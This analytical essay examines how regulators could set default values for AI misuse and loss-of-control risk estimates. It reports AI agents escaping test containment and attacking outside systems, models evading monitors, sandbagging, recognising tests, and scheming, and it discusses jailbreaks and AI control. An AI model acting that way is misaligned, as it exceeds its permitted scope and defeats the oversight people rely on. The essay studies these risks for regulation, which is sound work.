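| Three studies, only the lowest submitted | 0.042 | 0.067 | 7 in 8 |
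| Three studies, all disclosed, and their geometric mean replaces the default | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 in 8 |
| One study, reduction limited to half the default | 0.075 | 0.225 | 1 in 2 with a default of 0.1, none with 0.3 |
| One study, estimate multiplied by 3 before use | 0.1 | 0.2 | None |

In real cases, some low estimates are low for a good reason, but there are signs of the same pattern. The National Academies committee described cases in which EPA departed from a default, and the risk estimate went down in each one, though the committee noted that new data could also raise an estimate. This pattern alone does not show that companies held back bad results, because deliberately cautious defaults would be corrected mostly downward even without any selection.

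The most direct remedy is disclosure, which requires the applicant to submit every estimate it has made or commissioned, including those above the default. The regulator then combines them. For a factor that all applicants share, the regulator can also pool the studies from every application, which soon averages out their errors. Disclosure is hard to enforce because the regulator cannot easily tell whether it has seen every estimate. Companies may also respond by asking consultants for an informal opinion before anyone writes a number down.

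Registration lets the regulator see when a study is missing. Before testing begins, the applicant tells the regulator what it will measure, how many trials it will run and how it will turn the results into a probability. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2021 for products such as pesticides and food additives. Companies must notify the European Food Safety Authority before starting studies they commission to support an application, and an unexplained omission can delay the assessment. Registration is especially important where the regulator relies on confidence bounds. If a company ran 20 independent studies and submitted only the one with the lowest 95% upper bound, there would be about a 64% chance that this bound was below the true value.

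Registration works best for new experiments. It is less useful for the depot's old alarm records, because the owner can look at them before deciding whether to register an analysis. The regulator could instead fix the period and the formula for all owners, for example by requiring them to use all alarm records from the last five years.

A limit on how far applicants can go below the default caps the harm from studies that the regulator never sees. If no applicant can go below half the default, an applicant gains much less from a lucky study. But the limit applies equally to a depot with excellent operators and one with a lucky sample. Multiplying each estimate by its likely error has a similar drawback. If a depot's true value were 0.033, its study would show either 0.1 or 0.011. After multiplication by 3, the figures would be 0.3 and 0.033, so half of such depots would fail a requirement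 of 0.06 that all of them meet. The regulator can reduce this problem by allowing a larger reduction to applicants who let an independent tester appointed by the regulator run a registered trial and report the result whatever it is.

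## Applying defaults to AI misuse

Criminals and terrorists can use an AI system to plan an attack, write malicious software or solve problems in a laboratory. A developer who wants approval for a new system therefore has to estimate how many more attacks would succeed because of it. Much of that estimate concerns the potential attackers, and the developer knows little about them.

### The factors in a misuse estimate

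A simple estimate needs five numbers:

- **N**, the number of attempts per year
- **p**, the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI
- **u**, the uplift
- **s**, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets past the developer's safeguards, such as training the system to refuse dangerous requests
- **H**, the harm from each successful attack

Without AI, N × p attacks succeed each year. With AI, the attackers who get past the safeguards succeed with probability u × p, while the others still succeed with probability p:

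N × [(1 − s) × p + s × u × p] = N × p × [1 + s × (u − 1)]

Subtracting the N × p attacks that would have succeeded anyway gives

added attacks per year = N × p × s × (u − 1)

Multiplying this by H gives the expected harm. Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Because governments know more about attackers and developers know more about their own systems, a regulator could divide the factors as follows:

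| Factor | Who knows more | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | Government, from intelligence | Regulator, by a default or stipulated value |
| p, success without AI | Government, and it is the same for every developer | Regulator, by a default |
| u, uplift | Developer knows the system, but neither side knows its effect on real attackers | Developer, by a method the regulator prescribes |
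| s, share past the safeguards | Developer, who can test them | Developer, with evidence |
| H, harm per success | Government | Regulator, by a default |

When a regulator sets N, the developer still has some of the relevant evidence. Its usage logs show who has tried to misuse its system, so the regulator should ask to see them.

AI can also change the number of attempts. If attackers who get past the safeguards make v times as many attempts, u − 1 in the formula becomes u × v − 1. With an uplift of 1.4 and 50% more attempts, this term is 1.1 instead of 0.4, so ignoring the extra attempts would understate the added risk by almost two-thirds.

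The formula fails for attacks that nobody attempts today, because N is zero and the result is therefore zero whatever the uplift. For these attacks, the regulator has to specify how many attempts there would be with AI, and the developer has to estimate the probability of success directly instead of as a multiple of p.

### How researchers fill in the numbers

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has published the most detailed attempt to estimate these factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers choose attack scenarios, divide each into factors and estimate the risk without AI. They then select indicators of an AI system's ability, usually scores on standard tests, and ask experts how each score would change each factor. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines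 them into a distribution for the total risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies through flawed web software, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers estimated the number of such groups by starting with about 200 groups of the right size. They assumed that 40% attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw:

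200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which they round to 10

The best guess is 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40, and 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the best guesses gives 2,000 attempts a year, while the low ends give 75 and the high ends give 20,000. The range is this wide even for a common crime that police forces and security companies have studied for years.

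Some of the uncertainty comes from how "attempt" is defined. One published count gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Spread over about 3,000 criminals, that would be some 160,000 attempts each, or more than 400 a day. The count probably includes automated scans and emails that never led to a break-in. A developer who took N from one definition and p from another could misestimate the risk by a factor of thousands.

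Successful attacks are easier to count. LockBit, a ransomware operation that let other criminals (affiliates) use its software, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. A regulator could therefore fix the product N × p with more confidence than either factor alone. Fixing the product also prevents an applicant from replacing N without refitting p.

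To estimate uplift, the researchers used two tests of hacking ability, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to estimate how the ransomware factors would change if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert had to supply about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a group discussion.

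Because this took so much of the experts' time, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. They told it to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

The models leave out s and assume that attackers have full use of the AI, on the grounds that determined people can currently get round most safeguards. This is the same as setting s to 1, so a developer with excellent safeguards would get no credit for them.

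### Results of the cyber models

Murray and colleagues compared a world without AI with one in which attackers had the best AI of October 2025, which could solve just over half of the Cybench tasks. Expected damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks. The October 2025 AI increased expected damage most in email fraud by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

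The ransomware scenario shows why, since the human and simulated experts both assessed it. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

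A developer allowed to choose between the two panels would have good reason to pick the simulated one, because it costs less and gives lower figures. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to assess the risk of language models is circular, and that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. In this case, the company that makes Claude would be an applicant. A regulator that lets developers estimate uplift should at least prescribe who makes the estimates.

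Human experts also make mistakes. One of the nine estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same answer however difficult the tasks were. The human experts' distribution for the total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. A regulator that published the 75th percentile as a cautious value would therefore have understated the expected damage.

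In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts did sometimes argue that unreliable AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had, which lowers the mean. The researchers calculate the mean of a quantity as

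(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

With a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If an expert keeps the best guess but narrows the limits to 8 and 12, the mean drops to 10. If experts did this for three factors, the calculated risk would fall by about 60%.

Jackson and co-authors have proposed a different approach, which uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a level at which a regulator would act, for example by pausing deployment. They say the network can include defensive measures, which SaferAI's nine models omit. It cannot directly represent a feedback loop, such as attackers changing tactics in response to a new defence and defenders then adapting.

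Both approaches can miss whole categories of attack. At a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, experts warned that models covering only some scenarios may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. If five routes to a harm are equally likely and a developer models two of them, the true risk is 2.5 times the calculated one. A lower bound can help a company decide what to fix first, but showing that the risk is below an acceptance threshold requires an upper bound.

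The regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the list of scenarios and saying whether the threshold applies to the risk from each scenario or to their combined risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, US launch rules once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, which were later replaced with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer facing a combined limit would have a reason to leave scenarios out, unless the regulator had listed them.

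### A laboratory trial with novices

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork about uplift. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI systems from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

The main question was how many people would complete the whole workflow. About four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, or nearly tripling it.

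The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A developer can't use 1.4 directly as u, because an attack requires success at many tasks. If a project had five steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall uplift would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. Using the ends of the interval instead would give 0.2 and 123. Multiplying can also produce probabilities above 100%. About 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so no tool could make success at that task 2.62 times as likely.

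The trial also covered only laboratory work. An attacker would also have to plan the attack, obtain materials and release the pathogen, and AI might help more or less with those steps than with laboratory work. The participants were novices, who may benefit more than trained biologists from basic advice but be less able to use advanced advice. Later AI systems may give more help than those of mid-2025. Even a perfect estimate of laboratory uplift would still have to be converted into a risk. Murray and colleagues cite an attempt to do this by estimating how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

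If AI raised teams' success rate from 1% to 2.62%, a trial of complete attacks would need more than 1,000 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regulators will therefore have to rely on trials of individual steps and prescribe how developers combine the results.

### How the default sets the standard of proof

The following example uses invented numbers for everything except the uplift. A regulator fixes N × p at 0.01 for attacks of a certain severity, which means one success per century without AI. It will accept at most 0.0001 added attacks per year from a new system:

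0.01 × s × (u − 1) ≤ 0.0001, so s × (u − 1) ≤ 0.01

The developer has to meet this limit with some combination of low uplift and strong safeguards. If it uses an uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval for a single task, s can be at most 0.01 ÷ 1.62, or about 0.6%. With an uplift of 1.4, s can be as high as 2.5%.

The developer could support its figure for s by hiring people to attack the safeguards. If the regulator credits only the 95% upper bound, and the tests are independent, the number of tests without a breach depends on N × p:

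| Regulator's value for N × p | Largest s if u = 1.4 | Clean tests needed | Largest s if u = 2.62 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per year | 25% | 11 | 6.2% | about 50 |
| 0.01 per year | 2.5% | about 120 | 0.62% | about 480 |
| 0.1 per year | 0.25% | about 1,200 | 0.062% | about 4,900 |

With an uplift of 2.62, a developer with 500 clean tests passes if the regulator sets N × p at 0.01 and fails if the regulator sets it at 0.1, even though the AI system, safeguards and test results are the same. By choosing this value, the regulator decides how much evidence the developer must produce about its safeguards. The regulator may not notice that it has made this decision if it calls 0.01 a technical estimate and asks only intelligence analysts about it.

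The historical record does not settle the choice. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. If there had been no attack of the relevant kind for 30 years, and the rate had stayed constant, the 95% upper bound on N × p would be 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1 per year. A regulator that wanted to use 0.01 would need other evidence, such as intelligence showing that very few groups are trying. The regulator also can't tell from the record whether there were few attempts or many incompetent ones.

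The calculation is much simpler for a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so s is 1. Under the middle default, the uplift would then have to be no more than 1.01, and no feasible trial could show that it was that low.

### Safeguards that fail for everyone at once

The table is calculated as if each test were independent, but attackers share what they learn. A jailbreak, a technique for getting round an AI's safeguards, may work for anyone who copies it. In that case s is close to 0 until someone publishes the technique, then close to 1 until the developer blocks it.

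If there is a 10% chance each year that a jailbreak becomes public and works for 30 days, its contribution to the average s is

0.1 × 30 ÷ 365 = 0.8%

This is more than the 0.62% allowed in the example, even if nobody gets through at any other time. Five hundred clean tests before release would not reveal the problem. Blocking the jailbreak within 20 days would reduce the contribution to about 0.55%, so the regulator should ask for evidence of how quickly the developer detects and fixes a breach.

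Averaging s over all attempts can also understate the risk. Imagine that skilled groups make 10% of the attempts but account for 90% of the successes without AI. They get past the safeguards 5% of the time, and everyone else does so 0.1% of the time. Averaged over attempts, s is 0.59%, which passes. But because skilled groups account for most of the successes, each group should be weighted by its share of successes, which gives an s of 4.5%. The added risk is then about seven times the threshold if the uplift is the same for both groups. Skilled groups may gain less from AI, which would reduce that figure. A developer who tests safeguards with average users would miss this added risk.

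### A reference adversary for AI

A regulator could avoid choosing N by describing an attacker and requiring the developer to withstand it, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use a suitable five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. An operation at the lowest level is the work of an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. One at the third level is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months with up to $1 million. The highest level covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

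The regulator might require an AI system to withstand the third level. The developer, or preferably a tester the regulator appoints, would hire teams with that level's skills and budget and have them ask the system for help with a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The system would pass if no team got useful help.

This kind of test has advantages over a numerical limit on s. The regulator does not have to defend an estimate of how many terrorists there are, and the teams can search for weaknesses over months, as real attackers would. The test also accounts for attackers' skill, unlike an average over ordinary users.

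But it provides much weaker statistical evidence than the numerical example requires. If 20 teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on a team's chance of getting through is 14%, more than 20 times the 0.62% limit. A regulator can accept this if it believes very few such teams exist, but it is then relying on an unstated estimate of N. One attempt a year with a 1% chance of success without AI would give the same N × p of 0.01 as the example.

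A description of the adversary that suits a nuclear plant also needs changing for AI. Attacking a plant like a commando takes training, but an amateur can simply copy an expert's jailbreak. The reference adversary should therefore start with every technique already in circulation, whatever its own skill, and the test needs repeating when an important new technique appears. Attackers can also easily open many accounts and try thousands of times, so the description has to cover the number of attempts as well as the number of people.

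A combination would probably work best. Teams that match the reference adversary would provide the evidence on s, and the regulator's figure for N × p would determine how low s has to be. The regulator could then check whether its chosen attacker and frequency were consistent with each other.

### Attackers who adapt, learn and go elsewhere

Attackers change their methods, so any published figure for N or p will become outdated. The ransomware estimate above counts groups that both encrypt and steal data, but Cl0p, which is known for doing both, increasingly only steals it. Defenders also adapt, but SaferAI's models leave out their response because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. These changes are good reasons to revise a default, but developers' own estimates would be just as outdated, and harder to correct because each developer would have a separate one.

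As criminals come to use AI routinely, p will become harder to update because there will be few recent attacks without AI from which to estimate it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to measure uplift by recruiting participants for experiments. A regulator could also keep an older baseline, provided it states the baseline's date and accounts separately for changes in defences.

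Publishing the values might help attackers. They would learn very little from a single figure for N × p, and much of the ransomware estimate comes from public reports. A breakdown of p into steps is more dangerous, because attackers could see which step defeats most of them and where AI would help them most. They could also learn from the details of a reference adversary what they had to exceed. Participants in the workshop favoured sharing the general findings widely and giving the detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. For defaults, this would mean publishing the combined figure and showing its derivation only to developers and independent reviewers with clearance. The public could not check the derivation, so the developers should not choose the reviewers.

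The most difficult objection is that an attacker refused by one company's AI may use another company's. If so, the first company's safeguards protect nobody, and the formula overstates the risk that company's system adds. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether to count only competitors' systems or also the company's own. They worry that if estimates accounted for competitors' expected systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

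If two developers each release a system with an uplift of 2.62 and no safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own system would change nothing, so both would pass a test that credits diversion. Together, the systems would add 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.0162 attacks per year, which is 162 times the threshold. The regulator therefore has to set the baseline itself and exclude from it any system that it could also restrict.

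The regulator can reasonably treat systems beyond its control differently. If attackers have already downloaded a model that doubles their chance of success, refusing a new system will not take that model away. A new system with an uplift of 2.62 then adds only 0.62 to the existing uplift of 2, and the limit on s rises from 0.62% to 1.6%. But if the regulator updates the baseline after every release, ten successive systems could each add the permitted 0.0001 attacks per year, and together they would add ten times the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator should fix the date of the baseline and count the risk added by all later releases together.

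## Applying defaults to loss of control over AI

A misuse estimate starts with attackers, whom a government can at least try to count. In a loss of control, the danger comes from the AI model itself. Researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model behaves well while people are checking it and works against them when it gets the chance. The safety case has to include a probability of scheming, but neither the developer nor the regulator has a record to base it on.

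### Three factors

For one model, over the whole period in which its developer runs it, a simple estimate needs three numbers:

- **m**, the chance that the model has aims it would pursue against its operators
- **c**, the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing held it back
- **f**, the chance that containment and monitoring fail to stop it

An aim here means only a lasting tendency to steer towards some outcome. The estimate is the product:

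risk = m × c × f

If m is 0.1, c is 0.2 and f is 0.05, the risk is 0.001.

The developer has to estimate each number on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, so it needs the probability that containment fails against a model that is both hostile and highly capable. Tests on a cooperative model won't reveal that probability. If monitors miss 1% of an ordinary model's mistakes but would miss 20% of a capable model's deliberate sabotage, using 0.01 for f understates the risk by a factor of 20.

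The formula does not cover the case where a model with no hostile aims does great damage by taking an instruction too far. A safety case needs a separate estimate of that risk.

### Evidence on capability and containment

Testers can measure parts of c. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

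This does not make c equal to 1. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Breaking into a small simulated company also falls far short of causing a catastrophe. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. Because the outcome changed completely from Sol to Astra, a published default for c could be outdated within one model generation. The developer, or preferably an outside tester, should measure c for each model.

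A low test score is convincing only if the model did not deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could do this without the monitors detecting it. Evidence for a low c therefore depends partly on m already being low.

To estimate f, a developer can instruct a model to get past the monitors in a sealed environment and count how often it succeeds. The model serves as a reference adversary. About 300 independent attempts without a success would support a figure of 0.01. In OpenAI's tests of this kind, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Its written reasoning also revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Since containment may get weaker as capability grows, a developer shouldn't carry over its figure for f from an older model.

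### Why hidden aims are the hardest to estimate

A regulator can learn very little about m from the absence of past catastrophes. Suppose developers have released 40 advanced models without a catastrophic loss of control. If the models are comparable, the 95% upper bound on m × c × f is about 3/40, or 7.5%. The record is even weaker evidence about m alone, because if none of the 40 could have caused a catastrophe, the record would be the same even if all of them had hostile aims.

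Behavioural tests have a different problem, because a scheming model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for three days before its release. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

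Suppose a reviewer starts with m at 20% and thinks that half of all scheming models would recognise every test in a set. Those models pass. The tests catch the other half, and models without hostile aims always pass. After a clean result, m is

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11

More tests of the same kind would not lower this figure, because the only scheming models still passing are those that recognise the tests. The figure also depends heavily on the reviewer's starting estimate. The same clean result would lower an estimate of 50% to 33%, and one of 5% to about 2.6%.

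Jackson and colleagues write that probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, but language models can fail in ways that hide their errors. Experts dispute both the scenarios for catastrophic AI risks and the values that go into them.

### How low an informed estimate might go

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He uses "high assurance" to mean something like a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He puts the chance that companies make these cases below 20% if they build such AI within four years.

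One of his reasons is that the developer would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states, which he thinks no company is likely to manage in that time. The other is scheming. He gives perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence turns out so favourable that he would lower his estimate of scheming to around 3%. If every scheming model could cause a catastrophe, the developer would still need

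0.03 × 1 × f ≤ 0.0025, so f ≤ 0.083

Containment would have to cut the remaining risk about twelvefold. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold cut while staying competitive, and a 25% chance that it could not achieve a fourfold cut.

These are one person's judgments, and he says such estimates will be very sensitive to the starting assumption. The 3% is also his figure for an unusually favourable case, so a regulator that adopted 0.03 as a default for every model would be assuming favourable conditions before it had evidence of them.

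Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop work because it could not make the safety case. He thinks companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) has since reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems. This shows that a company will accept some delay for safety, but Greenblatt was writing about a pause of many years.

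Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early framework for AI safety cases, is more optimistic. He thinks it is possible to be more than 90% confident that superintelligent AI is safe, and maybe more than 95% if developers have a couple of years for careful research. They would start with a system they had good grounds to trust on a limited range of tasks, use it to develop a more capable one, and repeat the process, so that their trust in each system would rest on their trust in the one before it.

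Even 95% confidence leaves a risk of up to 5%, which is 20 times Greenblatt's limit. Small risks also add up along the chain of handovers. If there are ten and each is 99.5% reliable, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 5%. Clymer does not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years, so Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than their tone suggests.

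Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend safety cases on other grounds. They argue that work on AI safety cases relies too much on tests at the time of release. An aerospace system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and pre-release tests are only part of the argument for its safety. For AI, they would include decisions about training, such as changing the data or methods to limit a dangerous capability. Greenblatt has complained that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue for safety instead of collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk from the start. Their approach would give a regulator more to examine than test scores that a scheming model could have faked, but it is still hard to turn a record of good decisions into a value for m.

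### Three ways to treat m

Suppose the acceptance threshold is 0.0001 for each model over its period of use. A company that released 25 models, each exactly at this threshold, would reach a total of about 0.25%, the same as Greenblatt's limit. Suppose also that the regulator sets a limit on claims of 0.01 for f. This is stricter than the 1 in 10,000 at which nuclear regulators become wary of claims for software, but reactor software does not have to withstand a system that is trying to defeat it. A developer whose tests support the full credit must then meet

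m × c × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001, so m × c ≤ 0.01

| Treatment of m | Value | Largest c allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 0.001 | Any |
| Developer's estimate | 0.01 | Any |
| Published default | 0.03 | about 0.33 |
| Published default | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Assumption that the model is hostile | 1 | 0.01 |

If the regulator accepts an estimate of m of 0.01 or less, capability no longer affects the decision, because even a model that could certainly cause a catastrophe would pass. The developer knows the most about how it trained the model, but it also wants approval. German banks underestimated risk in similar circumstances, even though supervisors could eventually compare the banks' estimates with thousands of outcomes, which nobody can do for estimates of m.

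A published default below 1 stops each developer from arguing for its own figure, but it treats carefully and carelessly trained models alike. Suppose the default is 0.03 and a careless developer's true figure is 0.3. That developer will accept the default and can then deploy a model with c at 0.33. The true risk is 0.3 × 0.33 × 0.01, or about 0.001, which is ten times the threshold.

The five tests for fixing a factor give mixed results for m. The regulator has good reason to distrust the developer's estimate, which is often decisive and cannot be checked. However, m differs between models and depends on how the developer trains them, and governments have no better information about it. The regulator therefore has little basis for choosing 0.03 over 0.1 or 0.3, but it can assume a value of 1 without estimating anything.

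### What assuming the worst does to incentives

Setting m to 1 makes the safety case a conditional assessment, in which the developer has to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model were working against them. Researchers call this approach AI control. Approval then no longer depends on estimating m, the hardest number in the calculation.

The drawback is that c can be no more than 0.01. A model with c close to 1 would need f to be 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the lowest value the regulator will credit. Together, the assumption and the limit on claims amount to a ban on highly capable models. Some people would welcome a ban. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from treaties on chemical and biological weapons, that treats certain risks as intolerable and prohibits them instead of managing them. But a regulator that wants a ban should announce and defend it openly,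 since few people would notice one that followed from two technical assumptions.

The rule also gives developers no credit for alignment work, which tries to make models less likely to have hostile aims. A developer that cut m from 0.3 to 0.03 would make its model ten times safer without improving its chance of approval. OpenAI regards alignment as the main way to prevent harm from a misaligned model and monitoring as an additional layer. A rule that rewards only monitoring could move money and researchers away from alignment.

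If the regulator assumes that m is 1, developers would also have more reason to lower their estimates of c. A developer could do this by removing dangerous abilities, which would be a real improvement, or by testing for them half-heartedly. It therefore becomes more important to have an outside tester estimate c.

Relaxing the threshold would avoid the ban, but the regulator would then be implicitly estimating m through its choice of threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.001 with m set to 1 gives the same verdicts as a threshold of 0.0001 with m set to 0.1.

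A better reply to both objections is to start at 1 and grant credit in steps, each for a stated kind of evidence. These values are invented:

| Evidence the regulator has accepted | Value of m | Largest c allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| Independent inspectors have reviewed the training data and methods | 0.3 | 0.033 |
| The model has also passed tests written after its training, and seldom recognised them | 0.1 | 0.1 |
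| It has also completed a year of restricted, monitored use without a serious breach | 0.03 | about 0.33 |

This schedule gives developers a reason to do alignment work, because each step allows a model about three times as likely to be capable of catastrophe. The first step uses the kind of evidence that Feakins and colleagues want developers to collect. Astra would have trouble with the second step because it often recognised Apollo's tests.

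The sizes of the steps are policy choices, like toxicology's factors of ten. No experiment shows that an inspection of training records justifies cutting the probability of hostile aims to a third. Developers will train their models with the tests in mind, so the regulator would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often. The last step requires running the model for a year before the regulator has accepted the evidence, which is tolerable only if the restrictions keep c low in the meantime. Even so, a regulator can defend a schedule like this more easily than a single figure of 0.03, because the schedule gives no credit to a developer who has done nothing.

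### Whether the incidents of 2026 could anchor a default

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the head of the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models called it "the first true AI safety incident".

Two more organisations found similar behaviour in their own tests. Anthropic identified four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the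 live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Some were aimed at real people and organisations, but these failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

AISI's count works out to about one unsanctioned action for every six attempts. Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 300,000, mainly because AISI's attempts were all at hacking challenges with the internet available, while Anthropic's denominator includes any transcript that showed signs of a connection. A regulator would first have to decide which situations to count, and that decision would largely determine the default.

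The incidents provide more evidence about f than about m. OpenAI's containment failed against its own agents, and Anthropic's partner left a connection open by mistake. AISI's hardened network also had a misconfigured router. Nobody has published the number of similar tests in which containment held, so we can't calculate f from these cases. They do support a limit on how low a value developers can claim. A developer who claimed 1 in 10,000 for a comparable test environment would need strong justification, and the incidents suggest that even 0.01 may be too low unless someone independent has checked the configuration.

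Simulated tests give clearer percentages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a test in which AISI gave models difficult hacking challenges inside a simulation. Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

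The result depended on the wording of the task. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, though the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500.

Other tests even disagree about which model is worse:

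| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: attacked outside software in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get round a warning in a workplace task | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI: monitor flagged a serious misaligned action in a simulated coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

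If a regulator set m to AISI's 29.2%, Astra would pass only if c were 0.034 or less. If the regulator used the 0.4% from the reworded test, Astra would pass whatever its capability. If the regulator used the 0% from OpenAI's hacking test, Astra's calculated risk would be zero.

These percentages measure how often a model oversteps in a situation that testers designed to tempt it. They don't estimate m, which is the chance that the model has hostile aims at all. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before going further, which would be unexpected from a model with a secret plan, although it sometimes went ahead after an automated reply. If OpenAI is right, most of these actions belong in the separate estimate for models that take instructions too far. A low rate of overstepping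 doesn't prove that m is low either, because a scheming model would try to keep that rate low.

Astra may also have attacked because it suspected that the targets were not real, which AISI considers the main limitation of its result. But a tendency to attack whatever looks simulated could still do harm, because a model can be wrong about what is real. In earlier incidents, models from other companies said that parts of their environment were simulated and then took actions that went beyond their task.

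There are several more steps between an unauthorised action and a catastrophe. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 resembles AISI's scenario, that safeguards miss 1 attack in 100, and that 1 missed attack in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. For a billion tasks a year, the expected number of catastrophes is

0.292 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.3 per year

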